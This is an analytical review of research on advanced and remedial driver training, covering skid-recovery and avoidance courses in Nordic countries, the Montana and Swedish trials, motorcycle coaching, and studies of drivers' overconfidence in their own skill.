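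| Trial | What drivers got | Drivers | Relative risk of a crash (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, 1980 | Individual counselling | 95,068 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.05) |
| Virginia, 1980 | A driving manual, for some with a written test | 47,628 | 0.99 (0.93 to 1.05) |
| California, 1984 | A one-to-one session on avoiding accidents, or a pamphlet and test by post | 24,156 | 1.00 (0.93 to 1.07) |
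| California, 1987 | A home-study package about the speed limit | about 24,000 | 0.96 (0.88 to 1.04) |
| California, 1987 | A 90-minute group meeting, or a home-study package | about 19,600 | 0.93 (0.86 to 1.00) |
| California, 1978 | A safety film, or a driving test with counselling | 18,749 | 1.01 (0.93 to 1.10) |

Ker and colleagues do not describe any of these programmes as teaching drivers to control a car. The driving test in the 1978 trial came closest, because it gave drivers individual advice on their faults. Drivers assigned to it were about as likely to crash as the control group (relative risk 1.03) and somewhat more likely to have an injury crash (1.18, interval 1.00 to 1.38). The injury result is barely significant and one of many in the review, so it is weak evidence of harm. But the trial suggests that a single session of feedback on someone's driving has little or no benefit.

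For advanced courses, the review's pooled relative risk for crashes is 0.99, based on 47,761 drivers, but the training was even further from what most people would call an advanced course. All but 133 of the drivers were in the Virginia trial, where the "advanced driver education" was the manual. The other 133 were students at a Michigan high school, 19 of whom attended seven discussion workshops.

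Cochrane's plain-language summary, *Strong evidence that advanced and remedial driver education does not reduce road traffic crashes*, overstates the evidence. There is strong evidence that letters, manuals, interviews and short meetings do not reduce crashes. But very little of the evidence comes from courses in which people practise emergency braking or cornering with an instructor, so it cannot show that such courses are ineffective.

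Most of these programmes tried to change driving style, not skill. The organisers of two early Californian meetings, for example, wanted to "sell" good driving habits. The review therefore gives more support to the idea that it is hard to talk people into driving safely than to the idea that greater skill has no effect on crashes.

*How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition?*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road safety research institute SWOV, cites the review as evidence that further training does not lower experienced drivers' crash risk. It makes a possible exception for courses in large companies that teach drivers about their own limitations and how to read traffic. These courses differ in content and setting from most of those in the review, so they could work even though the pooled result is close to zero.

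The review is also old, as Ker and colleagues last searched for trials in October 2005. They left 26 further studies awaiting assessment. Judging by their titles, most of these also concern letters, interviews and courses for problem drivers, so adding them would probably not fill the gap in the evidence on car control.

### A Swedish course for young drivers

The Swedish trial, published in 2002, is the only one that Ker and colleagues describe as using practical exercises. The researchers recruited drivers aged 18 to 24 who were insured by Skandia and had accepted an invitation to a course. They assigned 1,502 to full-day and half-day sessions and 803 to no course.

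Over two years, insurers recorded traffic injuries for 14.5% of the course group and 15.5% of the control group. The relative risk was 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.20), so the course could have reduced injuries by as much as a quarter or raised them by as much as a fifth. The researchers lost track of 27% of the course group and 33% of the control group, which could have biased the comparison in either direction.

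These percentages seem high for injuries. Swedish uses the same word, *skada*, for injury and damage, so the figures may count insurance claims instead. In that case, the trial would have measured mostly minor crashes, but the comparison between the groups would not be affected.

The course mainly aimed to persuade young drivers that they needed larger safety margins. A clear benefit would therefore have supported teaching caution, and the lack of a clear benefit does not show that car control is useless.

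### Montana's one-day workshop

A trial in Montana came closer to testing car control. An American company had reported that graduates of its advanced course for young drivers had 77% fewer crashes than their peers, but those graduates had chosen to take the course. *Effects of Defensive Vehicle Handling Training on Novice Driver Safety* (Kelly and Stanley, 2006) describes a workshop that researchers set up to test such training more fairly, for teenagers who had finished high-school driver education six to twelve months earlier.

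In the summer of 2005, instructors taught up to 12 teenagers a day at a track in Lewistown. Each had about nine hours of instruction, part of it in a classroom. Three of the cars had SkidMonsters, devices for teaching vehicle control and skid recovery, and two had levers that let an instructor start a skid by working the rear brakes. The teenagers also practised getting back onto the road after running off it.

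The workshop also taught driving style. Instructors graded the students on ten habits, such as checking that the path ahead was clear and keeping four seconds behind the car in front. Each student went home with a report card and exercises to practise. The day ended with a timed team event around the track.

Stanley and Mueller followed the teenagers for four years and published the trial's final report, *Effects of Defensive Vehicle Handling Training on Novice Driver Safety*, in 2010. Of the 347 who had agreed to take part, 165 were in the workshop group and 182 in the control group. Random assignment seems to have worked, because about 18% of each group had had a crash before the workshop.

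The students got better at handling skids. Instructors put each of them into two skids at 30 mph and marked their responses from 1 (failure) to 5 (excellent). The average mark rose from 2.36 to 4.57 on the first skid and from 1.52 to 3.97 on the second. But the instructors were grading an exercise they had just taught, and nobody repeated the test later. The students may have lost much of this skill by the time they drove on an icy road.

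Improved skid handling did not lead to fewer reported crashes. The table shows the share of each group who reported at least one crash and the share who reported a citation, which in this survey included warnings and parking tickets.

| Survey year | Crash, workshop | Crash, control | Citation, workshop | Citation, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 35 of 147 (24%) | 37 of 138 (27%) | 20% | 30% |
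| 2007 | 40 of 125 (32%) | 43 of 145 (30%) | 31% | 45% |
| 2008 | 16 of 75 (21%) | 10 of 87 (11%) | 29% | 29% |
| 2009 | 14 of 82 (17%) | 13 of 85 (15%) | 21% | 18% |

The only large difference in crashes was in 2008, when the workshop group did worse. Stanley and Mueller report it as statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the counts in their table give a p-value of about 0.09. The difference in single-vehicle crashes that year was just significant, at 10 of 75 in the workshop group against 4 of 87 in the other group (p = 0.049). With five measures in each of four years, chance would produce about one such result on average. The result is still unfavorable to the workshop, because better car control should help most with crashes that involve no other vehicle.

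In 2008 the workshop group also drove more, at 8.5 hours a week against 6.4. After Stanley and Mueller divided each driver's crashes by hours driven, they found no significant differences in any year. But chance explains the 2008 gap in crashes better than driving time does, because the workshop group drove only about a third more yet was nearly twice as likely to report a crash. Dividing by hours also makes the averages erratic, because a crash by someone who drives one hour a week counts ten times as much as a crash by someone who drives ten.

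The workshop group reported fewer citations in the first two years, which Stanley and Mueller see as a possible safety benefit. Official records do not support this. In 2006, 15% of each group had an official citation for a driving offence, and in 2007 the workshop group had slightly more. Unlike the official records, the survey included parking tickets, so the workshop group may have reported fewer citations because it had fewer parking tickets, which a skid course has no obvious way of preventing.

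The trial was much too small to detect a modest benefit. Over the four years, 24.5% of the workshop group's survey returns recorded a crash, compared with 22.6% of the control group's. Even if each return counted as a separate person, the data would be compatible with anything from 15% fewer crashes in the workshop group to 37% more. Fewer than half of the participants replied in each of the last two years, and drivers who had crashed may have been more or less willing to reply.

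Stanley and Mueller also tested whether the report cards predicted crashes in the workshop group's first year. Students had about four times as many single-vehicle crashes for each point worse they scored, on a three-point scale, for keeping the car in balance. But students with worse marks also had fewer near misses and fewer citations. Only 19 students had reported a single-vehicle crash, and Stanley and Mueller tested ten categories of mark against four outcomes. These inconsistent results are more likely to be due to chance than to poor car control causing single-vehicle crashes while preventing near misses and citations.

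### Other courses at the wheel

The Maryland trial of a free skid lesson was larger than the Montana workshop trial, but few teenagers took the lesson. In the similar experiment in Portland, Oregon, young women who took the training crashed about as often as those who did not, while young men who took it appeared to crash more than those who did not over the next two years. Stanley and Mueller add that trained drivers had relatively fewer crashes on slippery surfaces. If that finding is sound, a course can help drivers in the situation it teaches without reducing crashes overall.

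Some researchers have measured outcomes other than crashes. Molina, Sanmartín and colleagues (2007), in *Post-license education for novice drivers*, tested a one-day safety course in Spain with 263 participants and used drivers' self-assessments and self-reported behaviour. Results on such measures can be inconsistent. SWOV describes a Dutch course that improved drivers' attitudes, self-assessment and acceptance of risk at one training site but worsened them at another, possibly because the people involved differed in how much they believed in the course.

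Austria requires new drivers to return for further training six times in their first two years. SWOV says that this may have reduced crash risk, but that the research was not methodologically strong. Longer training could plausibly work where a one-day course does not, but none of the trials here tested this.

### Motorcycle riders

Vehicle control should matter more for motorcyclists than for car drivers, because a motorcycle can fall over. A rider who brakes too hard in a bend may crash where a car driver would only slow down clumsily. But even a skilled rider may have no time to react when a car turns across their path.

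Kardamanidis and colleagues (2010), in the Cochrane review *Motorcycle rider training for the prevention of road traffic crashes*, could not tell whether training reduces crashes, injuries or offences. Most of the studies they found were not randomised, and the quality was poor. The review therefore does not rule out a benefit or harm from rider training, whereas large trials show that letters and meetings do very little for licensed car drivers on average.

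Kardamanidis and colleagues suggested that compulsory training before a licence may stop some people from completing the licensing process. That could reduce crashes even if the course taught nothing useful. Suppose a new requirement deters one in five would-be riders and doesn't change how the rest ride. If those who give up would have crashed as often as the others, total crashes among new riders fall by 20%, while crashes per rider stay the same.

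People who give up on motorcycling rather than take a compulsory course are unlikely to be typical riders. Crashes per rider may rise if most of them would have ridden only on sunny weekends, because those who remain will ride more on average, or fall if most are impulsive people who cannot be bothered with a course. So a before-and-after comparison cannot show on its own whether a compulsory course made anyone a better rider.

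Riders choose whether to take voluntary courses, and this self-selection may make training look harmful. Savolainen and Mannering (2007), in *Effectiveness of Motorcycle Training and Motorcyclists' Risk-Taking Behavior*, surveyed motorcyclists in Indiana. Riders who had taken a beginner's course were more likely to have crashed than those who had not, and riders who had taken it more than once were even more likely to have crashed. Savolainen and Mannering suggested that the course might be ineffective, change how riders see risk, or attract less skilled riders.

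The result for people who repeated the course fits the last explanation well, since a rider who struggles the first time has more reason to take it again. Some riders may also take a course because they have had a crash. The survey is therefore poor evidence that the training caused crashes.

A randomised trial in the Australian state of Victoria avoids this difficulty. In *Does an on-road motorcycle coaching program reduce crashes in novice riders?*, Ivers and colleagues (2016) offered some newly licensed riders a coaching session on public roads and compared them with riders who were not offered one. In the session, small groups rode with a coach and discussed their riding. Because all the riders in the trial already had a licence, the coaching could not change who became a rider.

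Ivers and colleagues found no reduction in crashes among coached riders over the following year. The coached riders reported more confidence, more riding and more speeding, which is consistent with riders using what they had learnt to ride more and faster. The crash result is more reliable than the findings on confidence and speeding, because it drew on police records as well as interviews. Discussing their habits with a coach may also have made riders more aware of their speeding, or more willing to admit it.

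## Compulsory skid training in the Nordic countries

Self-selection matters much less when a course is compulsory, because less careful drivers have to take it too. Sweden has required skid training for learner drivers since 1975. Norway introduced courses in slippery-road and dark driving in 1979, and Finland added skid training to its curriculum in 1990. Drivers in these countries drive on ice and snow every winter, so they have more use for the training than most. But Norwegian men had more crashes after one of the courses, and a large Finnish survey found no effect on slippery-road crashes.

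### Recovering from a skid and avoiding one

A car skids when its tyres need more grip than the road can give, often because the driver is braking or cornering too hard for the surface. Recovery training teaches drivers to regain control, for example by taking their feet off the pedals and steering where they want the car to go. Avoidance training teaches them to spot slippery surfaces early, slow down before a bend and leave a longer gap.

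Recovery skills can't shorten the distance a car needs to stop. Once the brakes are fully on, that distance is roughly

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction between tyre and road, about 0.8 on dry asphalt and 0.1 on ice. At 80 km/h a car needs about 30 metres on dry asphalt but 250 on ice. A driver who slows to 60 km/h before reaching the ice needs about 140 metres, a saving that no steering technique can match.

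The International Road Federation's *Training Drivers To Have The Insight To Avoid Emergency Situations* (2014), a position paper against teaching emergency manoeuvres, describes the early Norwegian and Finnish courses as short recovery training. The current Swedish course takes three to four hours, according to Körkortonline's *Skid training (part 2)*, a guide for learners.

In practice, courses often mixed the aims of teaching anticipation and teaching manoeuvring. *Conflicting goals of skid training* compared the views of instructors and students in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. The courses were mainly meant to teach anticipation, and instructors rated it above manoeuvring, but students who had just finished a course thought the two were equally important. This difference was the same in all four countries, which suggests that it came from something the courses had in common. One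 likely cause is that students spent much of their time on manoeuvring exercises, and people tend to remember what they practised better than what an instructor told them.

*Skid training what does it contain* reports a similar mismatch in the compulsory Swedish course. The study drew on training schedules, observations of lessons, and answers from instructors and trainees. Skill received the most emphasis at every stage, from the written goals to what trainees thought they had learned, yet the instructors believed they were mostly teaching insight into risk.

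SWOV's *What is the effect of skid courses?* concludes that short skid-recovery courses don't work and may do harm if drivers rely too much on their new skills. Skid-avoidance courses don't seem to do harm, but people who have taken one seem less inclined to stay off slippery roads. They could therefore have more crashes, even if they drive more carefully on each icy trip.

### Norway's courses for new drivers

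Under Norway's two-phase driver training system of 1979, new drivers took slippery-road and dark-driving courses during basic training, held a preliminary licence, and then took further courses in both during phase 2. Glad measured the effect of each part on crash risk in *Phase 2 in the Driver Education* (1988), a study for the Norwegian Institute of Transport Economics.

Neither the preliminary licence nor the phase 1 courses had any effect. In phase 2, the slippery-road course raised crash risk and the dark-driving course lowered it. Both effects appeared only among men and lasted a couple of years.

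The dark-driving result makes the slippery-road result harder to dismiss. If men in phase 2 had crashed more because they drove more or took more risks than the men Glad compared them with, the dark-driving course should have looked harmful too. However, Norwegian roads in winter are often both dark and icy, and if most men took the two phase 2 courses close together, it would have been hard to tell which course caused which change.

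Chance could also explain these results. Glad assessed the preliminary licence and four courses separately for men and women, which makes ten comparisons. If none of the measures had any effect and the comparisons were independent, two or more would still be significant at the 5% level about one time in twelve. The effects appeared only among men, but women may have had too few crashes to reveal effects of the same size.

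Glad suggested that the slippery-road course concentrated on car-handling skills, which left men overconfident and not wary enough of ice. This fits the result for men in phase 2, but it doesn't explain why the phase 1 course had no effect. Perhaps phase 1 students were still too inexperienced to feel like experts, or forgot the course while learning everything else.

An economic model gives a slightly different explanation. *Measuring car drivers skills economists view* argues that Norwegian drivers seem to overestimate the risk of driving before they take the course, and that the course then lowers the risk they perceive by more than it lowers their real risk of skidding. Suppose that at any given speed the course cuts the real risk by 10% and the perceived risk by 30%. A driver who speeds up until the road feels as risky as before will let the perceived risk rise by a factor of 1/0.7.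 If the real risk rises with speed in the same proportion, it ends up at

0.9 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.29

times its original level, an increase of 29%. In this model, drivers can crash more even though their view of the risk has become more accurate, because their earlier fear of ice had been protecting them. Glad's explanation requires them to become overconfident.

Norway later abolished phase 2. Christensen (1997), in *Calculation of the costs of driver training*, found that this slightly reduced the total cost of driver training to society.

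### Norwegian lorry drivers

Norway also had a compulsory slippery-road course for drivers of heavy vehicles. Such drivers have less freedom than motorists to stay at home in bad weather, so a course that made them more willing to go out on ice should have mattered less to them. Christensen and Glad (1996) studied the course in three ways:

- They compared the crash risk of drivers who had taken the course with that of drivers who had not.
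- They compared each group's risk on slippery roads with its risk on dry roads.
- They used logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how the odds of a crash vary with several factors at once, including whether a driver had taken the course.

All three methods pointed to more crashes among drivers who had taken the course, but only the first gave a statistically significant result.

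The second method is the fairest test of the three. Suppose trained drivers had 30% more crashes than untrained drivers on slippery roads and 20% more on dry roads. Most of the excess would then have little to do with ice, because dividing 1.3 by 1.2 leaves only an 8% increase specific to slippery roads. The simple comparison would attribute the full 30% to the course. It could also mislead if many of the untrained drivers had got their licences before the course became compulsory, since they would have been older and more experienced.

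If the three results come from the same drivers, they are also not independent evidence, because an unlucky sample would affect all of them. Christensen and Glad are uncertain whether the course raised crash risk, but conclude that it clearly didn't lower it. The International Road Federation leaves out most of that doubt when it reports the study as showing that the course "appeared to increase the crash rate".

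After a lorry and a car collided head-on near Harstad in January 2023, the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Report on head-on collision between a lorry and a passenger car* (2024) recommended that the lorry licence curriculum put more emphasis on safe winter driving. This doesn't conflict with the 1996 results, because a curriculum can cover winter driving without teaching skid recovery.

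### Finland before and after the 1990 reform

Finnish researchers compared drivers who got their licences in 1989, without skid training, with drivers who got them in 1990, after the course became compulsory. They chose 41,000 new drivers at random from the official licence register, half from each year, and posted them a questionnaire about how much they drove and any crashes in the 6 to 18 months after licensing. About 30,600 (74.7%) replied.

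Skid training had no effect on slippery-road crashes among either men or women.

The survey was far larger than most studies of driver training, but slippery-road crashes are only a part of all crashes. If 5% of drivers in each group had crashed on a slippery road, comparing two groups of about 15,300 drivers could reliably detect a relative difference of about 14%. If only 2% had, the difference would have to be about 22% to be reliably detected, and larger still among men or women alone. The result is therefore evidence against a large benefit or harm, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

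The researchers sent a second questionnaire to 1,300 drivers from the old and new curricula, just after they got their licences and again six months to a year later. Those who had taken skid training were more confident in their skills on slippery roads and less afraid of driving on them, but they didn't have more slippery-road crashes. The researchers argued that confidence isn't necessarily dangerous, and that the risk depends on how drivers use their skills and for what purpose.

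This weakens Glad's explanation that men crash more because skid training makes them overconfident, but it doesn't refute it. Greater confidence could have increased crashes about as much as better handling reduced them. Drivers who lost their fear of ice could also have driven on it more often, and their better handling could have offset the added exposure.

### The reported Finnish increase

Some reviews, including the International Road Federation's, say that compulsory skid training increased crashes in Finland. The Federation cites a 1992 report by Keskinen, Hatakka, Katila and Laapotti of the University of Turku, whose Finnish title means "Did the reform of driver education succeed?" The same research group later published the finding of no effect on slippery-road crashes.

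Both results could be correct if, for example, the earlier report counted crashes of all kinds or covered a shorter period. But the Federation gives no figure for the Finnish increase and doesn't mention the later result. The two reports concern the same reform, so they shouldn't count as one study that found harm and another that found no effect. The survey of 41,000 drivers is the better guide to whether the course affected crashes on ice and snow, because it measured those crashes specifically.

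The group's other work doesn't suggest lasting harm either. Keskinen, Hatakka and colleagues (1999), in *Driver Training in Finland*, report some favourable trends in new drivers' crash rates in the 1990s, after the reform. These trends are weak evidence of the effect of skid training itself, because an economic crisis cut travel at the start of the decade and Finland also introduced night-driving exercises and stricter controls on young repeat offenders.

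### How strong the evidence of harm is

The Federation also cites a review by Elvik and colleagues (2009) that combined six studies of special skills training, such as skid recovery and emergency swerving. Crashes rose by 12% after training for car drivers and by 45% after a course for ambulance drivers. The six studies probably include some of the Nordic evaluations, in which case the average is partly based on the same evidence.

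A 12% rise in all crashes is hard to reconcile with the Finnish survey if it comes only from how people drive on ice and snow. If a quarter of crashes happened on slippery roads, those crashes would have to rise by nearly half to raise the total by 12%, and the Finnish survey would have detected that. A 12% rise is easier to believe if skid training also makes people drive less carefully on dry roads, because the extra crashes there would not appear in a count of slippery-road crashes.

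None of the Nordic evaluations found that skid training reduced crashes. Two results point to harm, one among men in phase 2 in Norway and one among lorry drivers. The Norwegian phase 1 course and the Finnish course appear to have had no effect on the crashes studied. These findings make a large benefit unlikely and agree with the Maryland trial, where a free skid lesson brought no measurable reduction. The evidence that recovery training causes harm is weaker, because it comes mainly from Norwegian studies that each found one significant result for the slippery-road courses.

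Weather complicates comparisons between years, because a mild winter after a reform could make a useless course look effective and a hard one could hide a real benefit. Adjusting for the distance people drive on ice doesn't fully solve this. *Safety Aspects While Operating in Winter* (1989) reports that the share of crashes on slippery roads tends to stay the same, however much of their driving people do on them. If that share is 20%, a kilometre on ice is as risky as one on other roads when drivers do 20% of their distance on ice, but 2.25 times as risky when they do 10%. A mild winter could therefore raise new drivers' crash rate per kilometre on ice even if their skills hadn't changed.

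Reporting could also bias the results. A quarter of the drivers sent the Finnish survey didn't reply. People who had recently taken a skid course may also have been more likely to describe a road as slippery. That would have raised their count of slippery-road crashes and might have hidden a small benefit from the course.

The reforms may also have changed who got a licence. Some Finns may have hurried to get theirs in 1989 to avoid the new course, and others may have delayed because of the cost. If those who hurried were keen drivers who covered long distances, the 1989 group would have had more crashes for reasons unrelated to training. That would make the course look better than it was, so it can't explain why the researchers found no benefit.

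### Courses that teach avoidance and insight

By the late 1980s, Swedish researchers doubted recovery training. *Training to Counteract Skid Accidents*, a plan for a research programme, noted that several studies had found no reduction in crash risk. A Swedish experiment in the 1990s suggested that practising an emergency manoeuvre makes learners overrate their ability.

Sweden introduced a new syllabus in 1999 that stressed awareness of risk, anticipation and the driver's own limits. *Förarutbildningssystem i Sverige och internationellt* (Alger, 2018), a review of driver education for the Swedish authorities, describes how researchers compared the course before and after the change. Students and instructors both thought the new version was more about insight and less about skill. Both groups most often suggested giving the course more time. The evaluation examined teaching and opinions,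 so it doesn't show whether the change prevented any crashes.

Another Swedish trial randomly assigned learners either to practise only on a skid track or to practise there and visit an indoor safety hall. About 660 people in each group answered all three questionnaires, the last 18 weeks after the course. Learners who had visited the hall had better knowledge and attitudes. They also reported more improvement in wearing seat belts and securing loads, but any effect on speed didn't last. That is disappointing for a skid course, because speed largely determines a driver's safety margin on ice.

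In April 2009 Sweden split the training into two parts. According to *Risk education for car drivers*, a leaflet from the Swedish transport agency Transportstyrelsen, part 1 covers alcohol, other drugs, tiredness and risky behaviour, while part 2 is the old skid-track session with a focus on speed and safety. Körkortonline says one aim of part 2 is for learners to fail, for instance by being unable to get out of a skid, so that they experience what happens when they overestimate themselves.

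Researchers surveyed 778 new drivers in 2007, before the change, and used answers from 625 in 2009 who had taken both parts of the training. *En utvärdering av den utökade riskutbildningen* reports that the 2009 group felt they had learned more than the 2007 group about tiredness and about driving after drinking or taking drugs, but less about slippery roads, anti-lock brakes and traction control. Alger reports that more of the 2009 group intended to wear a seat belt in the back and stop a friend from drink-driving, but more also intended to break speed limits. Only about half of those sent the questionnaire replied in either year, so the differences may partly reflect who chose to answer.

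Finland responded with a second phase of training, which drivers take between six months and two years after getting a licence. They assess themselves, drive with an instructor who comments on their style, do track exercises meant to show how easily a car skids, and discuss the experience in a group. Keskinen and colleagues thought in 1999 that this phase seemed effective. The International Road Federation, drawing on research from 2010, says it doesn't seem to have reduced self-reported crashes much.

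The Federation's case for insight training is inconsistent. It says in its summary that such training "can reduce the crash rates" of young new drivers, but concludes that there is no clear evidence of this. The conclusion fits the evidence better. The harm done by a bad course is a reason to replace it, but evidence is still needed that the replacement has a benefit beyond avoiding that harm.

### A Norwegian course fitted to driver types

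If skid training makes some people overconfident and leaves others too nervous, instructors could teach the two groups differently. *Differensiert føreropplæring* (Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg, 2008) evaluated a course near Lillehammer that did this. A questionnaire sorted learners by whether they liked high speed and whether they saw the driver or the situation as the main source of danger. This gave four types: sensation seekers, risk takers, responsible drivers and safety seekers.

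Where possible, instructors then put learners who liked speed in one car and the others in another. In a braking demonstration, the first car was supposed to fail to stop in time and the second to succeed. The aim was to reduce the first group's confidence and increase the second's.

Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg compared 98 learners who took the new course with 71 who took the ordinary skid course, following both groups for one to two years. The relative risks are for the new course compared with the ordinary one.

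| Crashes counted | Measure of exposure | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Months with a licence | 0.86 | 0.50 to 1.23 |
| All | Distance driven | 0.94 | 0.55 to 1.33 |
| On slippery roads | Months with a licence | 1.19 | 0.65 to 1.73 |
| On slippery roads | Winter months with a licence | 1.15 | 0.61 to 1.69 |
| On slippery roads | Distance driven | 1.28 | 0.71 to 1.84 |

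None of the differences is statistically significant. The confidence intervals are wide enough that the new course could have halved crashes per month or raised them by nearly a quarter, so this trial can't show whether tailoring a course to the driver reduces crashes. It also can't show whether skid training is better than none, because both groups received it.

The trial casts doubt on the idea behind the course. The four types of learner started with about the same confidence in their driving, so the speed-lovers had no extra confidence for instructors to reduce. Confidence then rose in both groups, but without an untrained group it is impossible to tell whether this came from the courses or from driving more. Learners on the new course reported keeping a three-second gap more often, which is useful on ice. But in earlier interviews, sensation seekers and risk takers felt that the instructors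 had singled them out, and some of the more cautious learners also thought the treatment needlessly harsh.

### What electronic stability control changes

The Norwegian courses that Glad studied and the Finnish reform predate electronic stability control, which reached the market in the mid-1990s. The European Union has required it on all new cars since 2014. Sensors compare where the driver is steering with how the car is turning. If the two differ, the system brakes individual wheels and can cut engine power, often before the driver notices a skid.

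This system does much of what recovery training was meant to teach. It keeps working for years, whereas drivers soon forget manoeuvres they seldom use. It also does not rely on a frightened driver to make the right decision in the half-second when a mistake is most likely. A recovery course therefore probably offers the driver of a modern car less than it offered a Norwegian driver in the 1980s, but any false confidence it creates could be just as dangerous.

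Stability control can't create grip, however. A car that enters an icy bend much too fast will still leave the road, and the braking distances on ice worked out above barely change. Drivers still need to judge the surface and choose a suitable speed, so the case for avoidance training is largely unaffected. They could also drive faster because they have the system, just as they might after learning a new skill.

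Stability control also makes skid practice less realistic. With it switched on, a modern car is hard to skid at the low speeds of a training track. If instructors switch it off or fit a device that reduces grip, learners practise in a car that behaves differently from the one they will drive on the road. The exercise can still show how little grip ice offers, but it is less like a real emergency in ordinary driving than it was when Sweden made the course compulsory in 1975.

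## Confidence after vehicle-handling training

Researchers who think skid courses do harm usually blame overconfidence. They argue that a short course raises drivers' confidence in their skill more than the skill itself. The drivers then take more risks, they say, such as going out on icy nights when they would once have stayed at home, and crash more. Any step in this argument could be wrong even if the others are right. In Finland, for example, skid training made new drivers more confident on slippery roads, but they did not crash more often on them.

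The argument is about calibration, or how closely drivers' estimates of their own skill match their actual skill. A clumsy driver who knows they are clumsy is better calibrated than an excellent driver who expects to catch every skid. Well-calibrated drivers can still be unsafe if they enjoy danger. The International Road Federation adds that safe drivers must also judge the risks of the road correctly and want to keep them low.

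### Whether courses raise confidence more than skill

Gregersen tested the first step directly in *Young drivers' overestimation of their own skill* (1996), an experiment at a practice area in Stockholm. He randomly divided 53 learners aged 18 to 24 into two groups, and each learner had 30 minutes of training in a car fitted with equipment that simulated a slippery road. Instructors taught the "skill" group a braking and avoidance manoeuvre and told them exactly how to work the pedals. The "insight" group heard only a little theory and decided for themselves how to react in exercises meant to show them that skids are unpredictable and that their own ability is limited.

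A week later the learners came back, estimated their skill and took a test. The skill group rated themselves higher than the insight group, but Gregersen found no difference in the two groups' test performance. *The effectiveness of advanced driver training* (Beanland and Huemmer, 2021), a review for New Zealand's transport agency, adds that the skill group were more likely to overestimate how well they could handle a skid.

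This is good evidence that the type of training affects calibration. But Gregersen compared two kinds of training and had no untrained group, so the gap may have arisen because the skill group gained confidence or because the insight group lost it. If the learners were split evenly, each group had 26 or 27, enough to reliably detect only skill differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit from practising the manoeuvre. Gregersen didn't measure how the learners later drove on the road or whether they crashed.

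A New Zealand trial by Isler and colleagues (2011) suggests that lost confidence may be part of the explanation. Beanland and Huemmer describe three groups among 36 teenagers at a camp. One group spent a week on vehicle handling, another spent a week on hazard perception and judging their own skills, and the third had no training before the first evaluation. Afterwards, the handling group drove better on the road, while the judgement group was less confident. The handling group's confidence didn't fall in the same way, but Beanland and Huemmer don't report that it rose either. With about a dozen teenagers in each group, the trial could easily have missed a rise.

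Training doesn't always improve actual skill as much as instructors intend. Petersen and colleagues tested drivers before and after a two-day advanced course in Queensland and compared them with drivers who took only the tests. The trained drivers braked more smoothly, but in a car with anti-lock brakes they took longer to stop. A driver who left the course feeling better at braking would have been right only about smoothness, which matters less in an emergency than stopping quickly.

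Higher self-ratings after a course can also be justified, if the course made the drivers better. In the AAA Foundation's survey of 1,050 teenagers in Manitoba, those who had taken driver education rated their skill slightly higher than the others did. In a separate simulator study, trained learners made fewer errors, although the observers who counted the errors often disagreed with one another.

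Students' beliefs about the purpose of a course may affect how they judge themselves afterwards. *Conflicting goals of skid training* (Katila, Keskinen and Hatakka, 1996) found that students gave manoeuvring more weight than their instructors did. Katila and colleagues suggested that manoeuvring exercises raise students' confidence and may lead them to underestimate risks and drive faster. They didn't test this, because their questions were about the aims of the courses. But a student who thinks the main lesson is how to correct a skid may well feel ready to drive on ice after correcting a few.

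### How researchers measure self-assessed skill

Most studies ask drivers to compare themselves with others. In *I am a better driver than you think*, Roy and Liersch (2013) asked Californian students to score themselves from 0 to 100, where 50 meant better than half of other people. In *Comparative perceptions of driver ability a confirmation and expansion*, 178 people separately rated themselves, an average driver and a very good driver on eight scales, such as dangerous to safe and inconsiderate to considerate. Up to 80% rated themselves above average, but several of the scales describe character more than skill.

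Other questionnaires ask about particular abilities. *Self-Assessed Driving Skills and Risky Driver Behaviour Among Young Drivers* (Lajunen, Sullman and Gaygısız, 2022) used the Driver Skill Inventory with 1,058 Finns aged 18 to 25. The inventory separates perceptual-motor skill, such as controlling the car, from safety skill, such as driving carefully. None of these methods can show on its own whether a driver is overconfident, because that also requires measuring how the person drives.

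### Why "most drivers think they are above average" proves little

The best-known evidence of overconfidence comes from Svenson (1981), who asked 161 people in the United States and Sweden to rank themselves against the others in the experiment. *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers* (Koppel, Andersson and colleagues, 2023) repeated the study online with 1,203 Americans, who compared themselves with drivers in their own state. Some chose from ten categories like Svenson's, and others had an extra option marked "50% (average)". The table shows how many put themselves in the better half.

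| Group | More skilled | Safer |
|---|---|---|
| Svenson, United States | 93% | 88% |
| Svenson, Sweden | 69% | 77% |
| Koppel and colleagues, ten categories | 91% | 93% |
| Koppel and colleagues, with an "average" option | 78% | 91% |

The effect is real, but its size depends on whether the form offers "average" as an answer. When it did, about 15% of people chose it for their skill, which accounts for the drop from 91% to 78%. Without that option, someone who feels average has to choose just below or just above the middle.

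Svenson asked people for their position in a ranking, and only half of a group can be in its top half. His result therefore can't be explained by the common objection that most drivers can be better than average if a few are terrible. That objection applies to a mean, such as the mean number of crashes. If nine drivers have one crash each and a tenth has eleven, the mean is two, and nine out of ten have fewer.

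Benoît and Dubra (2011) make a stronger objection in *Apparent Overconfidence*, arguing that most people can rank themselves above the middle even when everyone reasons correctly from their own experience. Suppose that half of all drivers are good and have a 5% chance of a crash in their first few years, while the rest have a 45% chance, and that nobody knows which kind they are. After those years, 75% of drivers have had no crash, and each of them has a 63% chance of being a good driver (0.475 ÷ 0.75). Three-quarters of drivers would then be right to say that they were probably in the better half.

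This explanation has a limit. Suppose people place themselves in the top 30% only if they think they have at least an even chance of belonging there. If they judge their chances correctly, at least half of those who do so will be right, so no more than 60% of people can rate themselves that highly. In Koppel and colleagues' data, about 70% put themselves among the safest 30% of drivers on each version of the form, while 61% and 52% put themselves among the most skilled 30%. So drivers seem to overrate their safety, unless the respondents really were safer than most, but these figures are not clear evidence that drivers overrate their skill.

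*Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2013) reports two experiments with stricter tests, in which people still ranked themselves too highly. Both experiments used easy quizzes, so they show that the bias exists but not how large it is among drivers.

People also disagree about what good driving is. Roy and Liersch had students rank seven skills by importance and then rate themselves on each. In the first experiment, students gave themselves an average of 81 for the skill they considered most important and 63 for the least important. Two drivers can each be better than the other by their own standards. Differing standards don't fully explain the high self-ratings, however, because in a second experiment students who rated a single skill, such as braking or signalling, still gave themselves an average of 64, against 67 for driving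 in general.

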